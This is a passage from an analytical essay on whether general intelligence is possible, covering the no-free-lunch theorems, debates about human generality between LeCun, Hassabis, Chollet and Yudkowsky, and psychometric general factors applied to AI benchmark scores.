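In the 18th century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic alone doesn't, because tomorrow could be unlike every previous day without contradiction. Experience doesn't seem to either. Such expectations may have usually come true so far, but concluding that they will continue to come true assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, which is what needed justifying.

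Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the part of this argument about logic. Every learner fails on some possible problems, so mathematics alone can't prove that it will succeed. The theorems don't address the part about experience.

Equal weights express a strong belief, though they may look like a neutral way to admit ignorance. Lattimore and Hutter observe that if the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, someone who gives equal weight to every possible history of its colour must think it just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. In the inbox example, equal weights mean being certain that A and B reveal nothing about C, so there is nothing to learn and all learners perform equally well.

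Wolpert's answer was that the contrarian beats the copier on as many weightings as it loses, so equal weights are the average case and anyone who prefers others must justify them. Some weightings do favour the contrarian. If the two simple rules had no weight and the other six had equal weight, the contrarian would be right two-thirds of the time. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging over all weightings gives the weightings themselves equal weight, and that Wolpert hasn't justified this assumption. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds in this way.

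The philosopher Elliott Sober thought Hume had made a subtler mistake, which was to conclude that because every inference from observed to unobserved cases needs some assumption, they all need the same one. That is like concluding that because everyone has a mother, one woman is the mother of everyone. On this view, a spam filter relies on assumptions about email and a weather forecast on assumptions about the atmosphere. These assumptions still need support from earlier evidence, which relies on assumptions of its own, so the problem of justification remains. But it applies equally to narrow programs, people and general intelligences.

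### How critics use the theorems

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) cites a 2009 work by Edmonds for the conclusion that a general-purpose system, and even the concept of general intelligence, would be impossible. This follows if every possible problem counts equally. But the same assumption also rules out a good spam filter, because if every way of sorting the mail were equally likely, old messages would not help sort new ones. The argument therefore gives no reason to doubt general intelligence in particular.

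Hernández-Orallo notes that the result depends on how one counts problems. The no-free-lunch theorems follow if every possible set of answers counts equally. If problems are instead programs that generate the answers, they need unequal weights, like Legg and Hutter's, and some agents can then be better than others in general.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem as part of their argument that even human intelligence is specialised. They consider AGI infeasible if it is defined to cover every computable task, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. They restate the point in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better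 at them.

The restatement is a different argument, because in Wolpert's setting a learner with unlimited energy would still average 50%, since there is nothing in the data to find. The energy argument works only to the extent that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. A spam filter that learns English grammar, for example, has learned something that also helps with reading contracts. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can hurt when tasks compete for a network's capacity. A system also doesn't have to divide finite energy equally. It could give half to the most common task, a quarter to the next and so on, and neglect only the tasks that rarely come up.

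They predict that an AI that does both protein folding and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at protein folding. That may well be right, but the weak form of the independence premise requires only that a system be good at many tasks, which it could be even if a specialist beat it at each one.

### Do real problems have anything in common?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used compression to try to measure what real problems share. Short programs are so scarce that at most one in 512 random strings of digits has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Counting all possible datasets equally therefore means counting almost only noise. For most of the real datasets they examined, trained networks could compress the labels to well below the length that random labels would need.

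A shared tendency towards simplicity would be of little use if every subject still needed its own kind of learner. To test whether this is so, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks designed for images on tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. Image networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which isn't true of these pictures, but the networks still did well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks can be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

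They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. GPT-3, trained on a great deal of text, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas. Some of this preference seems to exist before any training. When they set the parameters of the older GPT-2 at random and had it generate strings of ten symbols, simple repetitive strings came up far more often than chance would predict.

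This is good evidence that one kind of inductive bias suits many subjects, but the image networks had to train on every table separately, so it doesn't show that a learner can do without data on each subject. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which biases to build into a model. That seems fair for an engineer choosing between designs, but the theorems are still a quick way to see that a learner with no bias could not generalize beyond the data it has seen.

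### How much does a preference for simplicity buy?

Lattimore and Hutter worked out what a learner gains if simple problems are more likely, using Solomonoff's weights, which favour simple problems much as Legg and Hutter's do. They proved that a learner that has seen all but a few of a very large number of cases can do better than chance on the rest. Their proof uses a learner similar to the copier. If every label so far has been yes, it guesses yes for the remaining cases, and otherwise it does no worse than chance. The rule "always yes" is so short that it keeps a minimum weight however many cases there are, which puts this learner slightly ahead of chance overall. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

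They proved something more useful about a learner that always adopts the simplest rule consistent with its data. When it has seen a small part of a large problem, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

2K / m

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true rule and m is the number of labelled examples. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner has 100,000 examples, it will be wrong at most about 2% of the time. The subject doesn't enter into the calculation, so the rule could be about junk mail or about tumours.

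A learner that prefers simple rules still needs representative examples. Suppose that the right label for each of the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, is its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, which are all labelled 0, it concludes that the label is always 0 and gets the other eight wrong. If someone had tossed a coin for each string to decide whether to show it, the learner would very probably have found the rule. Another practical difficulty is that no program can always find the simplest rule, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software as an approximation.

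### Regular worlds that defeat a learner

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter take Solomonoff induction to show that general learning needs only some structure, of any type, in the environment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, disputes whether this can be true of any learner a computer could run. He relies on an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

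For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s by giving each a probability, a computer can generate a string that the program will never learn to predict. At each step, the computer runs the program and adds the digit that the program gave the lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. The string therefore follows a rule, and a second program can predict it perfectly by running the first one and applying the same rule.

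Pointing out that real problems aren't equally likely doesn't answer this argument, because it doesn't weight problems at all. Solomonoff's procedure avoids failure only because no computer can carry it out. Sterkenburg adds that approximating it is hardly a goal, because any program counts as an approximation for some choice of reference machine. He is similarly cautious about 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random parameters favour simple functions, much as GPT-2 did. He considers this an interesting fact about one particular bias and thinks researchers should next ask which kinds of data it suits.

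Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already stated a no-free-lunch result that doesn't depend on weighting all situations equally. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This defeats the strong form of the independence premise, since no such learner can succeed in every environment.

The weak form survives, but it requires a world whose regularities suit the learner's bias, not just a world with regularities. Whether this condition holds depends on both the world and the learner, and a very wide range of tasks can meet it at once. Putnam's string fails to meet it because the string's maker uses a copy of the learner to work against it. Proteins and the weather aren't designed to defeat the learner, but a spammer with a copy of the filter might design messages to defeat it.

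### Can a machine choose its own assumptions?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to Wolpert is that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. A model is a set of possible rules, sometimes with weights. They don't claim that simplicity provides a free lunch. In the three-sender inbox, the algorithm could be "choose the answer with more weight behind it". With the weights in the last column of the table it behaves like the copier, and with weights that favour mixed rules it behaves like the contrarian. This algorithm is provably the best method for whatever weights it receives, and finding weights that suit the problem can be left to the user. To do that, the user needs to know something about mail, but doesn't need a theory about whether the universe is suited to learning.

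This accurately describes how people use machine learning. In recursive self-improvement, though, the machine would have to choose the models itself. The machine as a whole would then be a learner that works from data alone, and it would fail on some learnable problems.

A learner might still choose well on the problems it actually meets. Goldblum and colleagues treat a model and the person who selects it as a single learner. They calculate that even if the person chooses from 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's error rate on new examples of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate, with more than 99% probability.

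A machine could therefore revise its own inductive bias if it has data on which to test the revisions. If simple rules are more likely, as in the last column of the table, a contrarian that rewrote itself as a copier would raise its accuracy from one-third to two-thirds. That is the best any learner can do from knowing about A and B alone, so to improve further the machine would have to read some of C's mail, not rewrite itself again.

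## Are human beings an example of general intelligence?

Humans are the usual evidence that general intelligence is possible. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI systems from 0% to 100% against the abilities of a well-educated adult, calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". If humans are specialists, the weak form of the independence premise loses its best-known example.

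### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said in an interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December 2025, that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He gave the example of chess, which he said people "suck" at because good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves and they don't have the memory to do it.

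Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Universal intelligence is Legg and Hutter's term for success across all computable environments, and Hassabis did not claim that people have it. He accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorems mean any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

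LeCun had given a more detailed argument in 2019, in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun* interview. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. The device would lose no information, but neighbouring points in a scene would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to other cells nearby. LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

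He is probably right, and this would show that the visual cortex has a strong inductive bias. But a person can use more than their visual cortex. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so a programmer with recordings from the shuffled fibres could work out which fibres carry neighbouring points and undo the shuffling.

LeCun also counted the tasks that a visual system might face. If each fibre is either on or off, two fibres can form 4 patterns, and there are 16 ways to sort those patterns into two groups. With three fibres there are 8 patterns and 256 ways to sort them. With a million fibres there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways. (In the interview LeCun gives 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns. The correct figure strengthens his argument.) The visual cortex can compute only a minute fraction of these ways of sorting, but the same is true of any physical device,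 and almost all of the sortings are noise.

LeCun answers that what looks like noise may be structure that people can't perceive. He says we think we are general because "we are general of all the things that we ...". Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and treat the remaining details of its molecules' motion as heat, but LeCun thinks this motion may have a strong structure too.

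That possibility is hard to test, but Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, lists patterns that programs have found and people can't detect. For example, programs can predict someone's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, and extract passwords from the sound of typing. People therefore miss some useful regularities in our own world.

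Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single example of this kind disqualifies humans. He doesn't find this reassuring. On his definition, AGI is the same thing as superintelligence, and an AI could be dangerous without being general, by surpassing people in "a few strategic domains".

### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

In February 2026, LeCun set out his position at length with Goldfeder and colleagues, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a host of the podcast that started the argument. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, that an AI doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful, that there is no consensus on what AGI means, that the existing definitions are inadequate, and that researchers should instead pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

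They distinguish two claims behind the idea that humans are general. The first is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that a person can specialise in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They respond with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is not objectively good at chess, since computers play far better, and that he only seems good because other people are worse.

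Carlsen's losses to computers show that the limit on human performance is low, but they don't show that people can learn only a narrow range of tasks. Carlsen learned chess, and other people learn plumbing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend AI by arguing that particular failures don't rule out general intelligence, and the same argument should apply to people. Goldfeder and colleagues note that it is no longer particularly difficult to create a program that beats Carlsen, but humans write those programs, so people are bad at chess only if they have to play it in their heads.

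Chollet gave better examples in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. One is the travelling salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did much worse, and didn't even match the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. The two problems are very similar mathematically, so people's skill at finding short routes doesn't seem to come from a general ability to find the best option. Chollet concluded that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

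Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that people reason in a circle when they define generality by what humans can do, then hold up humans as the model of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly called most characterisations of AGI either circular or mystical, writing on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. This is a fair objection to a definition, but it doesn't affect the factual question of how many different things one human can learn to do.

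### Does the alternative avoid general intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI research to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers every computable task, as infeasible. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, since those abilities aren't general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", as impossible to assess because the list of tasks would never stop growing.

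A Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues expect two techniques to help. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, without people labeling examples. A world model lets a system plan by simulating the results of possible actions.

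This proposal relies heavily on the weak form. Humans can do a very wide range of tasks, and SAI has to cover even more. Goldfeder and colleagues say that such a system needs "strong assumptions about the world" and "generic knowledge", and they hope that world models will let it do some new tasks without any practice. This would work only if the tasks had a good deal in common.

SAI also has the same weighting problem as Legg and Hutter's definition, because the choice of tasks can determine which system counts as the faster learner. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks with "utility", but leave others to define it. Until someone does, their definition of SAI is about as hard to assess as OpenAI's definition.

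Their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore partly about the word "general". They also have a practical disagreement with people who expect a single model to do everything, since they favour many specialised systems. But AI research is a task humans can do, so an SAI could by definition learn to do it better than humans. Anyone who thinks SAI is achievable therefore accepts most of what Good needed to start his cycle.

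### The Turing-machine argument

Hassabis's claim that brains can learn anything computable refers to the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Systems that can run any program, like the universal computer Hall took as his model, are called Turing-complete. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) argues that humans are Turing-complete "in practical terms", at least with external supports such as pencil and paper. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that human minds can devise and analyse virtually any computation, as well as carry it out.

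Being Turing-complete is not very impressive, because a cheap home computer from the 1980s is roughly as Turing-complete as a person. That computer can run a brilliant program if somebody provides one, but a learner has to find the program. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) points out that a function counts as computable if a program for it exists, even if nobody can find it.

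Suppose a panel has 30 switches and a lamp. There are about a billion ways to set the switches, and for each one somebody has tossed a coin to decide whether the lamp lights and written the result in a table. The function from switch settings to lamp states is computable, since anyone with the table can look up the answer. Without the table, the only way to learn the whole function is to try every setting, which takes 34 years at one per second. With 40 switches, it takes about 35,000 years.

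Hassabis said "given enough time", but for some learning problems even unlimited time isn't enough. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees an endless series of inputs with their correct outputs and guesses a program after each one. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and keeps it. Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for every computable function that gives an output for every input, as *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) recounts.

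Gold's theorem implies that every learning method fails on some function. For example, an obvious method is to list all possible programs, shortest first, and always guess the first one that fits the data so far. But some programs never stop running, and since the learner can't always tell which, it can get stuck waiting for an answer.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* also shows that the learner can succeed if it only has to deal with functions that some program can compute in polynomial time. This means that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The learner can, for example, give each program on the list a time limit and drop those that exceed it. So Hassabis's claim is false if "anything computable" means every computable function and the data are only inputs and outputs, but a version of it holds for functions computable in polynomial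 time.

Even this version allows the learner far more time than is practical. A program 1,000 bits long could have about 2^1,000 shorter ones ahead of it on the list, a number with 302 digits. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who requires learning to be achievable with realistic resources. He writes that only certain simple classes of polynomial-time functions are known to be learnable in this sense, and that researchers widely conjecture that most of the others are not. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) applies the same restriction to its account of human thought, which includes only capabilities with a known polynomial-time method.

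Goldfeder and colleagues make a less technical version of this objection. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is a good answer to Hassabis. But most possible problems, like the lamp, have no pattern to learn, so a learner could handle most of the worthwhile problems in our world and still handle only a tiny sliver of the total.

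*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) warns against drawing conclusions from such cases. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this isn't a natural problem. The paper adds that learning may become easier when the data include the intermediate steps, which is how people usually teach. A child who saw only pairs of numbers and their products might never discover long multiplication, so teachers write out the working. People can learn much of what they know in a feasible time because somebody else has already found the method.

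### Body, culture and surroundings

Critics of AI have long argued that human intelligence depends on much more than the brain. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people can notice what is relevant without searching through everything they know, because their bodies have practised skills and needs that make some things matter more than others, and because they are always in a situation they already partly understand. He denied that they cope with the world by applying rules to neutral facts. Dreyfus was attacking programs whose facts and rules people had written by hand, so systems that learn from examples avoid some of his criticism. His point about bodies is harder to dismiss. In February 2026, LeCun was still saying that no robot could do what a cat can, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

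Chollet made a related argument in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He objected to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could become smarter independently of its situation. He suggested that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use the eight limbs, because the brain comes with built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and moving eyes. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of perhaps 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet concluded that improving the brain alone can't make an agent arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output.

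Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He begins by conceding that problem-solving depends on the environment, and says he knows of no major technical writer in the field who thinks otherwise. He then uses coin tosses to explain how one learner can still be more general than another.

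A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the 18th century, can learn the bias of any coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a 50% chance, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it predicts a coin that lands heads 73% of the time almost as well as a rule made for that coin. But if the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for each toss, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky thinks people are more general than Laplace's rule in this sense, and more general than octopuses, provided that the world contains such patterns.

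Yudkowsky's main example is the Moon. People can function there and octopuses can't, although neither species evolved for it. The Moon has enough in common with Earth for past experience to remain useful. If the charge of an electron changed unpredictably from one measurement to the next, he says, humans would stop functioning too. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes a similar point about deserts, tundra and oceanic islands, where humans have settled despite evolving on the African savannah. It calls general intelligence a "meta-capability" that helps people acquire other capabilities.

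These are good examples of range, but they also support some of what Chollet said. The astronauts needed spacesuits and a rocket, and hundreds of thousands of people worked on the programme that sent them. People in the tundra need warm clothes, and most learn from others how to make or get them.

Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to an octopus's body. But he expects people at a console could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He compares children who grow up without culture to animals that grow up in the dark. The visual cortex needs light early in life to develop properly, because light was always there during evolution and the brain could evolve to depend on it. Other people were always there too, so children's need for them doesn't show how much of intelligence has to come from outside,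 or that an artificial mind would need the same upbringing.

He also points out that chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings as much as humans do, and that dependence didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter. A chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn algebra, so the brain clearly matters too.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much experience a learner needs. It needs some to get from general assumptions to a particular problem, but Yudkowsky notes that this doesn't tell us whether it needs three days or three decades. The human case can't settle the question for machines, because it shows only how long people take.

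### How much the human case proves

A baby born today has much the same kind of brain as its hunter-gatherer ancestors, but it could grow up to be a surgeon, a plumber or a pilot. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can adapt and specialise "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". People can learn calculus, so that range would have to be very broad.

A sceptic could reply that people designed many of these tasks for themselves. A cockpit's controls and displays suit human hands and eyes, and a chessboard has only 64 squares. But physicists also learned to predict the behaviour of electrons, which nobody designed to suit people, though they needed a great deal of mathematics and equipment. So people can learn about parts of the world very unlike anything their ancestors had to deal with, even if they miss some patterns that a program can find in a photograph.

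This is strong evidence that the weak form is possible. One kind of learner can cover an enormous range of tasks, at least when it has a human body, a long education and knowledge accumulated by earlier generations. This evidence doesn't show that a machine could cover that range without equivalents of these, or that any existing AI does.

People also learn from a lot of data. LeCun estimates that the public internet contains about 10^14 bytes of text, roughly as much data as a child receives through its eyes in four years. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the child can learn from it, but a four-year-old has still had a lot of experience.

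The range also consists mostly of things a person could have learned but didn't. Someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon can't spend the same years becoming a physicist, and can't copy a physicist friend's skills. Yampolskiy notes that an AI could, at least in theory, combine abilities that are spread across different people.

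## Is there one general ability behind many different skills?

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do better than average on very different ones. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, lay behind performance on all of them. If he was right, and if machines have something similar, a self-improving machine would have one quantity to increase, as Good's argument seems to require.

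Psychologists have confirmed the correlations between human mental tests many times. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that they appear across cultures and that there is evidence of a general factor even in mice. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

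### A general factor from three tests

Suppose that a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, and their scores have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis, which goes back to Spearman, treats each test score as the sum of a part that comes from the general factor and a part specific to the test. The weight of the general factor in a test is called the test's loading. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

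This is enough to work out the loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles gives the square of vocabulary's loading:

(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles, or about 50% on average. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as typical for people.

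A single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the example doesn't show that such a factor exists. A fourth test would be more informative. If one factor explains all four tests and the fourth has a correlation of 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.5, and its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles must be 0.35 and 0.30. Different correlations would mean that one factor is not enough.

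Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. For the same table, that sum captures about 66% of the variation, because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Even with three unrelated tests, it would capture 33%. Percentages from different methods, or from different numbers of tests, are therefore hard to compare.

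### Explanations without a general ability

Factor analysis doesn't show what the factor is. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the correlations could come from overlap between tests. On his theory, the mind has many small, separate elements, often called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 bonds that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses 50 of them chosen at random, two tests will share about 25 bonds. That is half of what each uses, so their scores will have an average correlation of 0.5. The model produces correlations about as large as those psychologists find in people, without including a general ability.

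Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow arithmetic lessons, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of new words. If two abilities start out uncorrelated and equally variable, and each then gains a quarter of the other's starting level, their correlation rises to 0.47.

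Krakauer reports that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. This is good evidence that the factor doesn't depend on which tests the psychologist chooses. It doesn't refute Thomson, though, because two large sets of tests would draw on nearly all the same bonds.

Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. A pattern across people may not describe what happens within any one of them. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. A general factor also depends on differences between people, so if everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no general factor, even though everyone could still think.

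An intelligence explosion depends on how changes within one system affect its abilities. If Thomson's theory were true of machines, a machine that got better at arithmetic would improve at other tasks only to the extent that they used the same bonds. If abilities reinforce each other, as van der Maas thinks, improvements could spread from task to task without any general ability behind them, and self-improvement might work quite well.

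### One dimension across AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, as a mental test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses this analogy, which it calls mathematical rather than cognitive, to separate what models' scores have in common from what is specific to each task.

Ilić and Gignac studied 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on all the tests were positively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower factors, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

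The general factor looks stronger in these models than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test and left out spatial ability. Many of the tests also had hundreds of questions, more than a person could answer without getting tired, so chance had less effect on the scores. Ilić and Gignac avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement.

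More recent studies support the main finding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors are larger than random data would produce.

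Krakauer reports the highest figure, with the first principal component capturing 90% of the variation among 19 models. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only those 19 had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis.

These models came out while nearly everything about AI was improving, and that alone can create a general factor. If someone tested children aged 4 to 16, the older ones would do better at reading, sums and throwing a ball, so scores on all three would correlate strongly. Comparing children of the same age would be fairer. Krakauer did something similar by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance.

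He also argues that the factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. When he added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

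After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that the benchmarks tended to be negatively correlated, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. Some of this is arithmetic, because his general factor is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, and what remains after subtracting an average must sum to zero. A model that scores above its own average on one benchmark must score below it on another. For five equally variable benchmarks, this forces an average correlation of −0.25, and he found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more interesting. They were competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

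### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned the common factor into a scale. Models released years apart are difficult to compare because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to link the benchmarks. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the hard one is. Models tested on only one of the two can then be placed on the same scale.

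The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for a model's predicted score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should get 73%, and one 20 points above it should get 88%. Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the scores it has collected.

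The evidence for a single dimension is that the formula's predictions fit well. The index itself is not evidence, because the formula assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks with each other and found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that correlations will be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models.

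Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum score. It compares the index to an IQ test, and says that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The index therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks, as any measure of intelligence depends on its weights. A model's mathematics score can also differ from its general score, for example 160 against 155.

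An index like this ranks models, but the distances between their scores are harder to interpret, so it may not supply the vertical axis that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that judging whether progress is accelerating requires a scale that is linear in capability, not just one that ranks models correctly. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as estimated by the research organisation METR. A series of models that gained 5 points every few months would then be improving steadily on the index and exponentially in task length.

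### What the second dimension captures

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only just larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at long tasks on a computer but bad at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. This pattern was hard to interpret until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

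Anthropic focused on coding and on tasks where a model acts on its own, and its models became very good at these without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that improvements don't automatically carry over from one skill to others. The evidence is limited because it rests on a dimension that barely stands out from noise.

Some benchmarks differ more clearly in how they rank models. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' results on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles with their results on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. A model that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena. The rankings also did not reliably match those on practical tasks, such as answering questions about code.

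These disagreements are compatible with a strong general factor. If scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.68 and the usual bell-shaped spread, the benchmarks will rank about three-quarters of all pairs of models in the same order and the rest in opposite orders. Most of these reversals will involve models with similar scores. An overall score may therefore be of little use for choosing between this year's best models, even though it easily separates them from models of five years ago.

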